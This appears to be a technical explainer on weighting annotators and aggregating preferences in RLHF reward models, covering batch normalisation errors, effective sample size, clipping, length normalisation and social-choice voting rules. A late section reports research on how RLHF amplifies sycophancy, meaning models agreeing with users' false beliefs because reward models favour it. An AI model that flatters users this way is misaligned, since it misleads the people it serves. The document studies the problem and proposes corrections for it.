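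The way a project finds its annotators can also make them unrepresentative. People with many contacts on a platform are easier to reach, whatever their age or ethnicity, so they can be over-represented. *Graph-Preference Learning* uses information about the connections between people to give these annotators less weight. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, it came closer to the target population's preferences than standard methods did. However, it requires data on the network, which a crowdwork company may be unable or unwilling to share.

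A developer can check for such bias by working harder to recruit a small random sample, with higher pay, reminders and an option to take part by phone. If these reluctant annotators prefer the same answers as the easily recruited members of their groups, the population weights are more credible. If they don't, the developer has evidence of bias that neither the census nor the existing comparisons could provide.

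## When weights fail in training: batches, variance and overfitting

After a developer chooses a weight for each annotator, the training code still has to apply it correctly. Large models train on many devices at once and in small batches, so code that averages the loss separately on each device or batch can distort weights that are right for the whole dataset. Even when applied correctly, weighting makes estimates less precise, and a network that fits its training data perfectly may turn out much the same whatever the weights.

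### A mean of means

Suppose two devices share a batch of 1,000 tokens, with 100 on one device and 900 on the other. Each device takes the mean loss over its own tokens, and the software then averages the two means. A token on the first device gets a weight of 1/200 and a token on the second gets 1/1,800. The developer wanted a mean over all 1,000 tokens, but tokens on the first device count nine times as much as those on the second because of which responses shared a device. To get the intended mean, each device has to sum its losses and divide by the total number of tokens on all devices.

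The same error can occur on a single device. To save memory, developers often use gradient accumulation: they split a batch into micro-batches, process them one after another and add up the gradients before updating the model. The update should be the same as if the whole batch were processed at once. In October 2024, the developers of Unsloth and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used open libraries, corrected code that had averaged the micro-batches' mean losses instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. With micro-batches of 100 and 900 tokens, each token in the smaller one again counted nine times as much as each token in the larger one.

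Current libraries offer both versions, sometimes under confusing names that may lead a developer to pick the wrong one. Swift's *Loss Types*, a documentation page for an open training library, lists an option called BNPO that divides by the token count of the local batch, and one called DAPO that divides by the count across all processes. This DAPO option is a token mean over the whole batch, while the original DAPO pools tokens within each prompt's group. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* uses a token mean by default, and its alternative, "prompt_mean", is actually a sequence mean.

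Two terms in one objective can also be averaged over different numbers of tokens. PyTorch's code averages the main loss over the response tokens only, but it averages the optional penalty for straying from the reference model over every position, including padding, where the penalty is zero. If responses of 100 and 900 tokens are both padded to 900, 1,000 of the 1,800 positions hold response tokens, so the penalty's effective weight is 56% of its coefficient. Counting prompt tokens in the average lowers it further.

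### Weights that cancel inside a batch

Annotator weights add a subtler problem. A common way to apply them is to divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch:

$$\hat L_B = \frac{\sum_{b \in B} w_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_{b \in B} w_b}$$

When the loss is divided by the total weight in the batch, the weight of a comparison that is alone in its batch cancels out. Take two equally common comparisons with weights of 1 and 9 and gradients of 0 and 1. The weighted average gradient should be 0.90. With one comparison per batch, half the batches give 0 and half give 1, so the average is 0.50, as if there were no weights. With two per batch, a quarter of the batches give 0, a quarter give 1 and half give 0.90, so the average is 0.70.

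The middle column of the table continues this example. The right-hand column applies the same calculation to the annotator mean for Ana, Ben and Cho. Each number in that column is the share of support for detail that the reward model would learn.

| Items per batch | Weights of 1 and 9 | Ana, Ben and Cho |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
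| Correct value | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Training for longer does not help, because every batch has the same bias on average. Larger batches do. The batch loss is a ratio of two random sums, like the Hájek estimator, and for a batch of $n$ items its bias is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w^2(g-\mu)\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[w]\big)^2}$$

where $g$ is an item's gradient and $\mu$ is the correct weighted average. This comes to $-0.14/n$ for the two items. For the three annotators, with $g$ as the choice of detail, it is $+0.54/n$. The bias pulls both results towards the unweighted mean.

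In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) normalise the soft panel's weights in this way, summing the denominator across devices when there is more than one. The length of their runs implies about 33 comparisons per update, enough to make the bias small if the denominator covers all 33. But the experiments ran on one GPU with gradient accumulation, and if the code normalised each micro-batch separately, the weights would have partly cancelled. This could be another reason the soft panel barely beat the unweighted model.

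Two simple methods avoid the bias. The first is to divide by a constant, such as the average weight in the dataset. A batch with one of the two items then gives 0 or 1.8, which averages 0.90 but has a standard deviation of 0.9. The second is to draw items in proportion to their weights and take a plain mean. A batch of one item then gives 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.90 but has a standard deviation of 0.3.

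### What the optimiser cancels

Some scaling errors do no harm. Most developers train language models with the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Apart from weight decay, the size of each step is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by 10, so the step hardly changes. Forgetting to divide by the number of devices, for example, usually makes little difference.

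Adam does not cancel relative weights. If each of Ana's comparisons pushes a parameter up by 1 and each of Ben's and Cho's pushes it down by 1, the overall push is +0.6 (0.8 − 0.2) under the comparison mean and −0.33 (1/3 − 2/3) under the annotator mean. Adam rescales the size of the push but preserves its sign, so the parameter moves in opposite directions under the two rules.

A scale that changes from batch to batch does not fully cancel either. Because $m$ and $v$ average over many batches, a batch whose loss is twice as large as usual affects the model more than the batches around it. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* gives two more exceptions. If the objective includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, scaling the reward changes the balance between reward and penalty. Also, $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning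 code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be large enough to matter when gradients are small.

### The price in precision

Unequal weights make an average noisier because it depends heavily on a few observations. Suppose the observations $y_c$ are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their weighted mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\sum_c w_c y_c}{\sum_c w_c}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_c w_c^2}{\big(\sum_c w_c\big)^2}$$

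A plain mean of $m$ observations has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_c w_c\big)^2}{\sum_c w_c^2}$$

Under the annotator mean, each comparison's weight is 1 divided by the number of comparisons its annotator made. The weights sum to 3 and their squares sum to 1/80 + 1/15 + 1/5, or 0.279, so the 100 comparisons are worth about 32 equally weighted ones. Under the population weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, they are worth about 23. The design effect, which is the ratio of actual to effective sample size, is 3.1 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

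A few prolific workers made most of the 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming project. Giving all workers equal total weight would reduce the effective sample size to at most about 10,600 attacks.

Kish's formula can understate the loss of precision when the observations with the largest weights are also the noisiest. Ben and Cho choose detail 30% of the time, so their choices have a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for Ana's. The standard error of the estimated support for detail therefore rises from 3.4 percentage points under the comparison mean to 8.0 under the annotator mean, while the formula gives 6.0. The annotator mean is still the better choice for a developer who wants the mean over people, because the comparison mean misses it by 28 points. With this much noise, the comparison mean would have the smaller typical error only if the two means differed by less than about 7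 points.

PyTorch's code reports an effective sample size during training, using Kish's formula. The weights in the formula are the probability ratios between the current model and the one that generated the responses, so a high value does not show how evenly annotators' preferences count.

### When one person's choices resemble each other

The calculation so far treats each comparison as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable if only the preferences of Ana, Ben and Cho matter. But if the three stand in for a larger population, Ana's 80 comparisons are strong evidence about Ana and much weaker evidence about everyone else.

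The standard design effect for this is $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons per person and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation between one person's choices. With 40 comparisons each and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 4.9, so 1,000 comparisons from 25 people are worth about 204. When people have unequal workloads or weights, the effective sample size becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left[\sum_i W_i^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N_i}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

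where $W_i$ is person $i$'s share of the loss and $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that person made. The table applies this to the 100 comparisons.

| Intraclass correlation | Comparison mean | Annotator mean | Population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 32 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.06, the annotator mean is more precise than the comparison mean as well as fairer to each person, because the comparison mean relies heavily on Ana. Equal weights can therefore improve precision when the goal is to learn about people beyond the annotator pool. The formula can also guide how a labelling budget is spent. If 100 comparisons came from 100 different people, equal weights would lose no precision, but recruiting and training more annotators costs money.

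### Clipping the largest weights

Survey statisticians often limit the noise by capping the largest weights. Sana and colleagues mention clipping weights as an option for the soft panel when a few annotators account for too much of the total weight.

Cho's comparisons have the largest weights under the annotator mean. Clipping those weights to match Ben's gives each person the same share of the total weight as accepting at most 15 comparisons per person would. But clipping keeps all 100 comparisons, so the effective sample size is 54 instead of 35.

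Whether clipping helps depends on how much bias it adds. Here it lowers the standard error from 8.0 points to 6.0, but it moves the expected support for detail from 50% to 56%. Counting both noise and bias, the typical error is 8.3 points, slightly more than without clipping. With a larger dataset, clipping would compare even less favorably, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias.

Clipping also predictably reduces the influence of the people the weights were meant to help, because the largest weights belong to people who labelled little or who come from groups with few annotators. A developer who clips should therefore report the resulting shares of influence, since they describe the population the model is trained for. The clipping in GRPO is a different operation and does not change annotators' weights.

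### Long responses have noisier gradients

In reinforcement learning, the length of a response affects how noisy its gradient is. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), who proposed *VL Norm* (also called Delta L Normalization), note that a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If each token adds about the same variance $V$ and the tokens are roughly uncorrelated, the gradient of a response with $T_i$ tokens has variance $V T_i$. They checked this with 128 responses to one mathematics question and found that the squared deviation from the average gradient grew in proportion to length.

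They then looked for the weights $x_i$ that give the combined gradient the lowest variance, given a fixed total weight. The variance is $V\sum_i T_i x_i^2$, and the solution is

$$x_i \propto \frac{1/T_i}{\sum_j 1/T_j}$$

In the earlier group of two good 100-token responses and two bad 300-token ones, each short response gets 37.5% of the weight and each long one gets 12.5%. The variance is 25% lower than with equal weights.

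Within a group, these are the same relative weights as in GRPO's sequence mean, but VL Norm keeps the group's total weight constant. This removes GRPO's imbalance between prompts with long and short answers.

He and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but their proof treats response lengths as fixed numbers unrelated to the gradients. In practice, correct responses may be systematically shorter than incorrect ones. In the example, the weights leave a net push of 0.5 on the shared opening tokens, where an unbiased gradient would give 0. VL Norm therefore reduces variance but has the same kind of within-group length bias as GRPO.

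The method may still train better models. He and colleagues compared it with other rules on two Qwen2.5 models, using mathematics problems and CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. They also tested a milder version that divides by a power $\alpha$ of the length, where $\alpha = 0$ gives every response equal weight. The table shows accuracy at the best point of training, with the same advantage formula for every rule.

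| Rule | CountDown, 3B / 7B | Mathematics, 3B / 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean (GRPO) | 81.1 / 82.7 | 50.9 / 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Token mean (DAPO) | 80.0 / 80.4 | 50.5 / 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 78.1 / 79.0 | 50.2 / 57.6 | 66.2 |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 83.8 / 79.7 | 51.7 / 59.2 | 68.6 |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 84.7 / 82.1 | 50.6 / 59.0 | 69.1 |

The constant divisor has the lowest average, even though it is the only rule here with an unbiased gradient, ignoring clipping and scale. This is consistent with variance mattering more than bias in these runs, but most of the gaps are small and the best $\alpha$ differed between the two tasks. The largest gain over GRPO was 3.6 points, on CountDown with the smaller model, where responses often exceeded the length limit.

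### When a network fits every example

All of this assumes that the weights affect the finished model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that they sometimes don't. They trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data the effect had largely disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

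The shape of the loss explains why. Once a model ranks a comparison correctly with a large reward gap $u$, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-u}$. Multiplying by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-u} = e^{-(u-\log w)}$$

so a weight of 16 has the same effect as reducing the gap by 2.8. That is a lot when the gap is 3 and very little when it is 50. If a model can rank every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss by widening all the gaps, and the weights gradually become irrelevant.

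Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the parameters of a linear model approach the same direction for any positive weights, the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. But convergence is extremely slow, at a rate of one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weights can still matter in any training run of realistic length.

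Preference training usually stops early. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through its data, and DemPO's soft-panel run made two passes. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle with the more extreme weights, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4. Weights should therefore still have much of their effect in such short preference runs, though a larger model may fit its data in fewer passes than BERT did.

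### Disagreements that a model can memorise

For the weights' effect to fade, the model must also be able to fit all the examples at once. If Ana and Ben judge the same two responses and choose differently, no reward gap can fit both choices. However long training lasts, the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability for each response matches its weighted share of their choices. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models, in which the weights continue to determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

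The effect of weights is most likely to fade when each pair has only one judge, even if the annotators disagree a lot. If Ana and Ben judge different pairs, a large model can memorise her preference for detail on her pairs and his preference for concision on his. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by reversing 5% of the image labels. The network memorised the wrong labels too, and the weights again had little effect.

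One remedy is to keep the reward gaps from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. However, the strength of the penalty also determines how much the weights count. Suppose a comparison's reward gap $u$ carries a penalty of $\lambda u^2/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising the comparison's weight from 1 to 16 widens its gap from 1.6 to 3.7, or 2.3 times. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the gap grows from 7.2 to 9.7, or 1.3 times. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy would therefore change the annotators' influence without intending to, and early stopping has the same drawback.

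In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure of weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/u$ for a gap of $u$. A weight of 16 then has the same effect as dividing the gap by 16, which matters as much for large gaps as for small ones. On two image datasets, classifiers trained with their weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the weighted standard loss.

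This solution is less attractive for preferences. The logistic loss makes the predicted probability match the weighted share of choices, which links the model to a population average. Other losses generally lack this property. In one setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, the weights that work well are roughly the cube of the usual correction, so a group with a tenth as many examples would get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. Such weights may improve accuracy on a balanced test set, but they no longer reflect how many people each annotator represents.

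Removing data has a more lasting effect than reducing its weight. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some images of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class and stayed there, and weighting the loss did not reverse this. A hard panel removes annotators in the same way, so its effect on who is represented should survive many passes, while a soft panel's could fade. But deletion wastes judgements the developer has already paid for. If several annotators judge the same pairs instead, the model cannot fit all their conflicting judgements by memorising them, so the annotators' weights continue to matter.

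## What equal weights leave to the aggregation rule

Equal weights for Ana, Ben and Cho produced a tie between detailed and concise answers, although two of the three prefer concise ones. Even perfect weights determine only how much each person counts. An aggregation rule must then combine their preferences into one behaviour. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, compares such rules. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons applies one of these rules, whether or not its developers intended it to.

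### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this rule as the Borda count, which scores each response by how often people prefer it to a random alternative. The paper proves that the reward model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a model that can give each response any reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order.

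A short proof by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also allows some responses to be more common than others, provided that both responses in a comparison are independent draws from one distribution $D$. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, its slope with respect to each reward is zero, so for every response $y$

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

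where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The right side is the Borda score of $y$. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows each response's share of the votes against each rival, its Borda points (the sum of those shares), and its reward when all pairs are equally common.

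| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival by 55 to 45, but B has the most points because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 45% do. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best language model multiplies the odds of B over A by about 200. Everyone already has equal weight, so there is no imbalance between people for reweighting to correct.

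There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with strong but divided support. Critics object that it rewards blandness. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries get the highest Borda score and the lowest average reward.

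The Borda count can also disagree with both the majority and the average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the others, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the others, and C is worth 2 to everybody. A has the highest average and wins a majority against each rival, but B has more Borda points, 1.3 against A's 1.2. They also prove that the Borda count ranks responses in order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response.

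Real reward models cannot set each response's reward independently, and this can make the outcome worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a theorem that if rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, standard losses can rank a response below one that every voter likes less. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that the fitted ranking can contradict majorities even if every pair has the same number of comparisons.

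### Which pairs people see

The winner between A and B depends on how often C appears. If C makes up a share $D_C$ of the sampled responses, B's Borda score exceeds A's by

$$0.5\,D_C - 0.05$$

B therefore ranks first if C makes up more than 10% of the sample, and A ranks first if it makes up less. Suppose the language model writes ten versions of A, ten of B and one of C, and people care only about the content. C is then 5% of the sample, and A ranks first. Adding two more versions of C raises its share to 13% and puts B first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce such near-duplicates.

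Loss weights have the same effect, because weighting a comparison more heavily is equivalent to sampling it more often. If all three pairs are equally common, A overtakes B once comparisons between A and B have more than 4.5 times the weight of the others. A developer who gives extra weight to comparisons between the strongest responses, hoping to make the reward model more accurate on them, could change which response wins.

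How often each pair is sampled can change the learned ranking only when no single set of rewards fits everyone's combined choices. If one set fit, it would minimise the loss however often each pair appeared, and the sampling would affect only precision. When no set fits, more data does not remove the effect. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups and three responses, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data.

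They found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as candidates and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With uniform sampling, the Borda winner was an answer that each group placed second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability produced a different winner. Because they selected this question, the result shows that the sensitivity can occur with real opinions but not how often it does. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

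*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could affect the ranking.

### Four rules, four winners

Different outcomes count as fair under other rules. The table shows how often a model would give each response under four of these rules, without the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last row assumes that people value their first choice at 1, their second at ½ and their last at 0.

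| Rule | A | B | C | What it treats as fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0% | 100% | 0% | The most broadly acceptable response wins |
| Majority rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | A response that beats every rival wins |
| Population shares | 55% | 45% | 0% | Each group gets its favourite in proportion to its size |
| Worst-off group | 33% | 67% | 0% | The least satisfied group does as well as possible |

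**Majority rule.** A is the Condorcet winner here, meaning that it beats every other response by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. This puts A first, but it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote.

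Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) handles cycles by replacing the reward with a search for a model whose answers no competing model would beat on average. In this example, that model gives each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for it with an example in which three of five people rank blue first, but the Borda count picks red. In the example with A, B and C, however, any response NLHF gives is the last choice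 of a third of people.

Kim and colleagues start from four axioms. The first two require that raising a response in someone's ranking never reduces its probability, and that the model favours one response over another if everyone prefers it. The other two are new and apply to groups of people with the same first choice. One guarantees each group at least some fraction of its proportional share, and the other limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

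Picking a random person and giving their favourite response would satisfy all four, but pooled comparisons do not reveal how many people put each response first. They do give an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ votes for it against every rival, so their share of the population cannot exceed its worst result. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit:

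$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The limits for A, B and C are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. They add up to one, so the method recovers the exact shares. With more groups, the limits are usually too high and the result is only roughly proportional. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both be proportional in this sense and always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing that winner would leave the other groups with nothing.

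In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the standard reward-based method beat a random film 78% of the time but never recommended some groups' favourites. The proportional method won 60% of the time and gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share. Its gains were less consistent in tests with a 3-billion-parameter language model. With simulated preferences about colours, the worst-represented group got 9% of its proportional share, compared with none under DPO, but the win rate fell from 86% to 62%. On a dataset of writing-style preferences, the worst-represented group's percentage rose from 38% to 50% with almost no drop in win rate. On one about levels of expertise, it rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers in the last two tests, so they provide little evidence about people.

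Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want reinforcement learning to preserve the proportions of annotators' preferences. They show that a 51–49 split among annotators can become all or nothing in the model's responses, even with a perfect reward model. They also show that the usual penalty for departing from the reference model pulls the model towards that model's probabilities instead of the annotators'. They replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the distance between the model's behaviour and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure.

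With two responses, this method makes the weights show directly in how often the model gives each one. For Ana, Ben and Cho, the model would give detailed answers 78% of the time under the comparison mean, 50% under the annotator mean and 42% under the population weights. With three responses, the method reproduces the flaws of the fitted rewards. The model would give C 12% of the time, although everybody prefers B.

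**The worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) draws on the egalitarian principle that a society should do as much as possible for its least well-off members. It fits a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and maximises

$$\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the table, choosing A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time gives both groups an average value of 2/3. This result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same if the people who prefer B made up 1% of the population. That protects minorities but lets a very small group count as much as everyone else together.

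Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that preference comparisons cannot show which group is worst off. Adding 100 to all of one group's rewards would not change any of its choices, but it would stop that group from ever being the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the reference model, but choosing that baseline is another judgement about fairness. *MPO* (2025) also reports practical problems, finding that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step instead.

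### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Maximising average satisfaction requires knowing how strongly people prefer each response, and comparisons are poor evidence of this. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can lower average satisfaction. They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that a person chooses one response over another with probability $\sigma(\kappa \times \text{difference in utility})$. A larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the worst possible population.

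Suppose $\kappa = 5$. About 20% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority choose their favourite 99% of the time, and the majority choose against it 62% of the time. The minority care ten times as much, but their choices are only about four times as far from 50–50. Because the majority is four times as large, the two groups cancel out and all comparisons split 50–50. No method can then tell the responses apart, even though the minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

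Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

NLHF achieves this limit. Without a constraint on distance from the reference model, the distortion of standard RLHF is at most the square of this limit. The table expresses these results as the share of the best possible average utility that each method is guaranteed to reach.

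| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | at least 92% | at least 85% |
| 5 | 99% | at least 39% | at least 16% |

With a constraint, standard RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The reward model fits the most common pairs at the expense of rare ones, and a tight constraint may limit the language model to the responses in a rare pair. NLHF keeps the same guarantee however the developer samples the pairs. Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

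Some groups can also suffer large losses even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that extends NLHF's guarantee to every group in a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. The method gives different users different answers, so it requires information about which groups each user belongs to.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, lower than NLHF's figure, because training one policy for everybody had raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups after looking at a separate part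 of the data, partly for their unusual preferences, so other groups might gain less.

### Reasons to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can gain by lying about their preferences. If the 55% who favour A all claimed to rank B last, B would drop from 1.45 points to 0.90, C would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. A would still win if only slightly more than 35% of the population lied this way.

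Exaggeration also works with two responses. If Ana chose the detailed answer every time instead of 90% of the time, support for detail would rise from 78% to 86% under the comparison mean and from 50% to 53% under the annotator mean. Equal weights limit what one person can gain, but even the smaller rise, under the annotator mean, would multiply the odds of a detailed answer by almost four when $\beta = 0.1$.

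The proportional method by Kim and colleagues limits how much a whole group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group with a population share of $w$ cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, which is 72.5% for a group of 45%. In the film experiment, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF and about 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method. Paid annotators who will never use the model have little reason to lie, but companies and campaigners who can vote on a public platform may have more.

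### A bias that annotators share

Weights shift influence from some people to others, so they cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If Ana, Ben and Cho choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60%, 70% and 65% of the time, every set of weights gives a weighted average between 60% and 70%. If most but not all annotators had the bias, putting enough weight on the others could cancel it, but the weights would no longer represent the population.

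Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias of this kind. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let $g$ equal 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the optimum, reinforcement learning changes the rate of agreement by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

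If high-reward responses agree more often than others, training increases agreement. Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose annotators prefer agreement in 52.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterwards.

To measure the bias in existing reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion to each. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

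Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the weights. They subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the reference model. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.1. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and they have not yet tested this minimal penalty in training.

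They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people may favour responses that confirm their own mistakes. Participants in PRISM and in Bai and colleagues' study did both. Having someone else judge the answers might reduce the bias, but this is a conjecture.

Before correcting a shared preference, a developer has to decide that it is a bias. That decision is easy to defend when the user has made a factual error. But if every annotator preferred detailed answers, the same correction would overrule them.

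### The case for pooling

Pooled averaging is simple. It needs one reward model and an ordinary loss, and the developer doesn't have to sort people into groups or find out which group each user belongs to.

Shirali and colleagues looked for a version of DPO that would learn the average reward across different types of people. Even with a judgement from every type on every pair, their solution could use only the pairs on which all types agreed, and they proved that no such loss can use the rest. Training a separate reward model for each type would use all the data but require more compute and storage. A less demanding option is to record which comparisons came from the same person, because two judgements per person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

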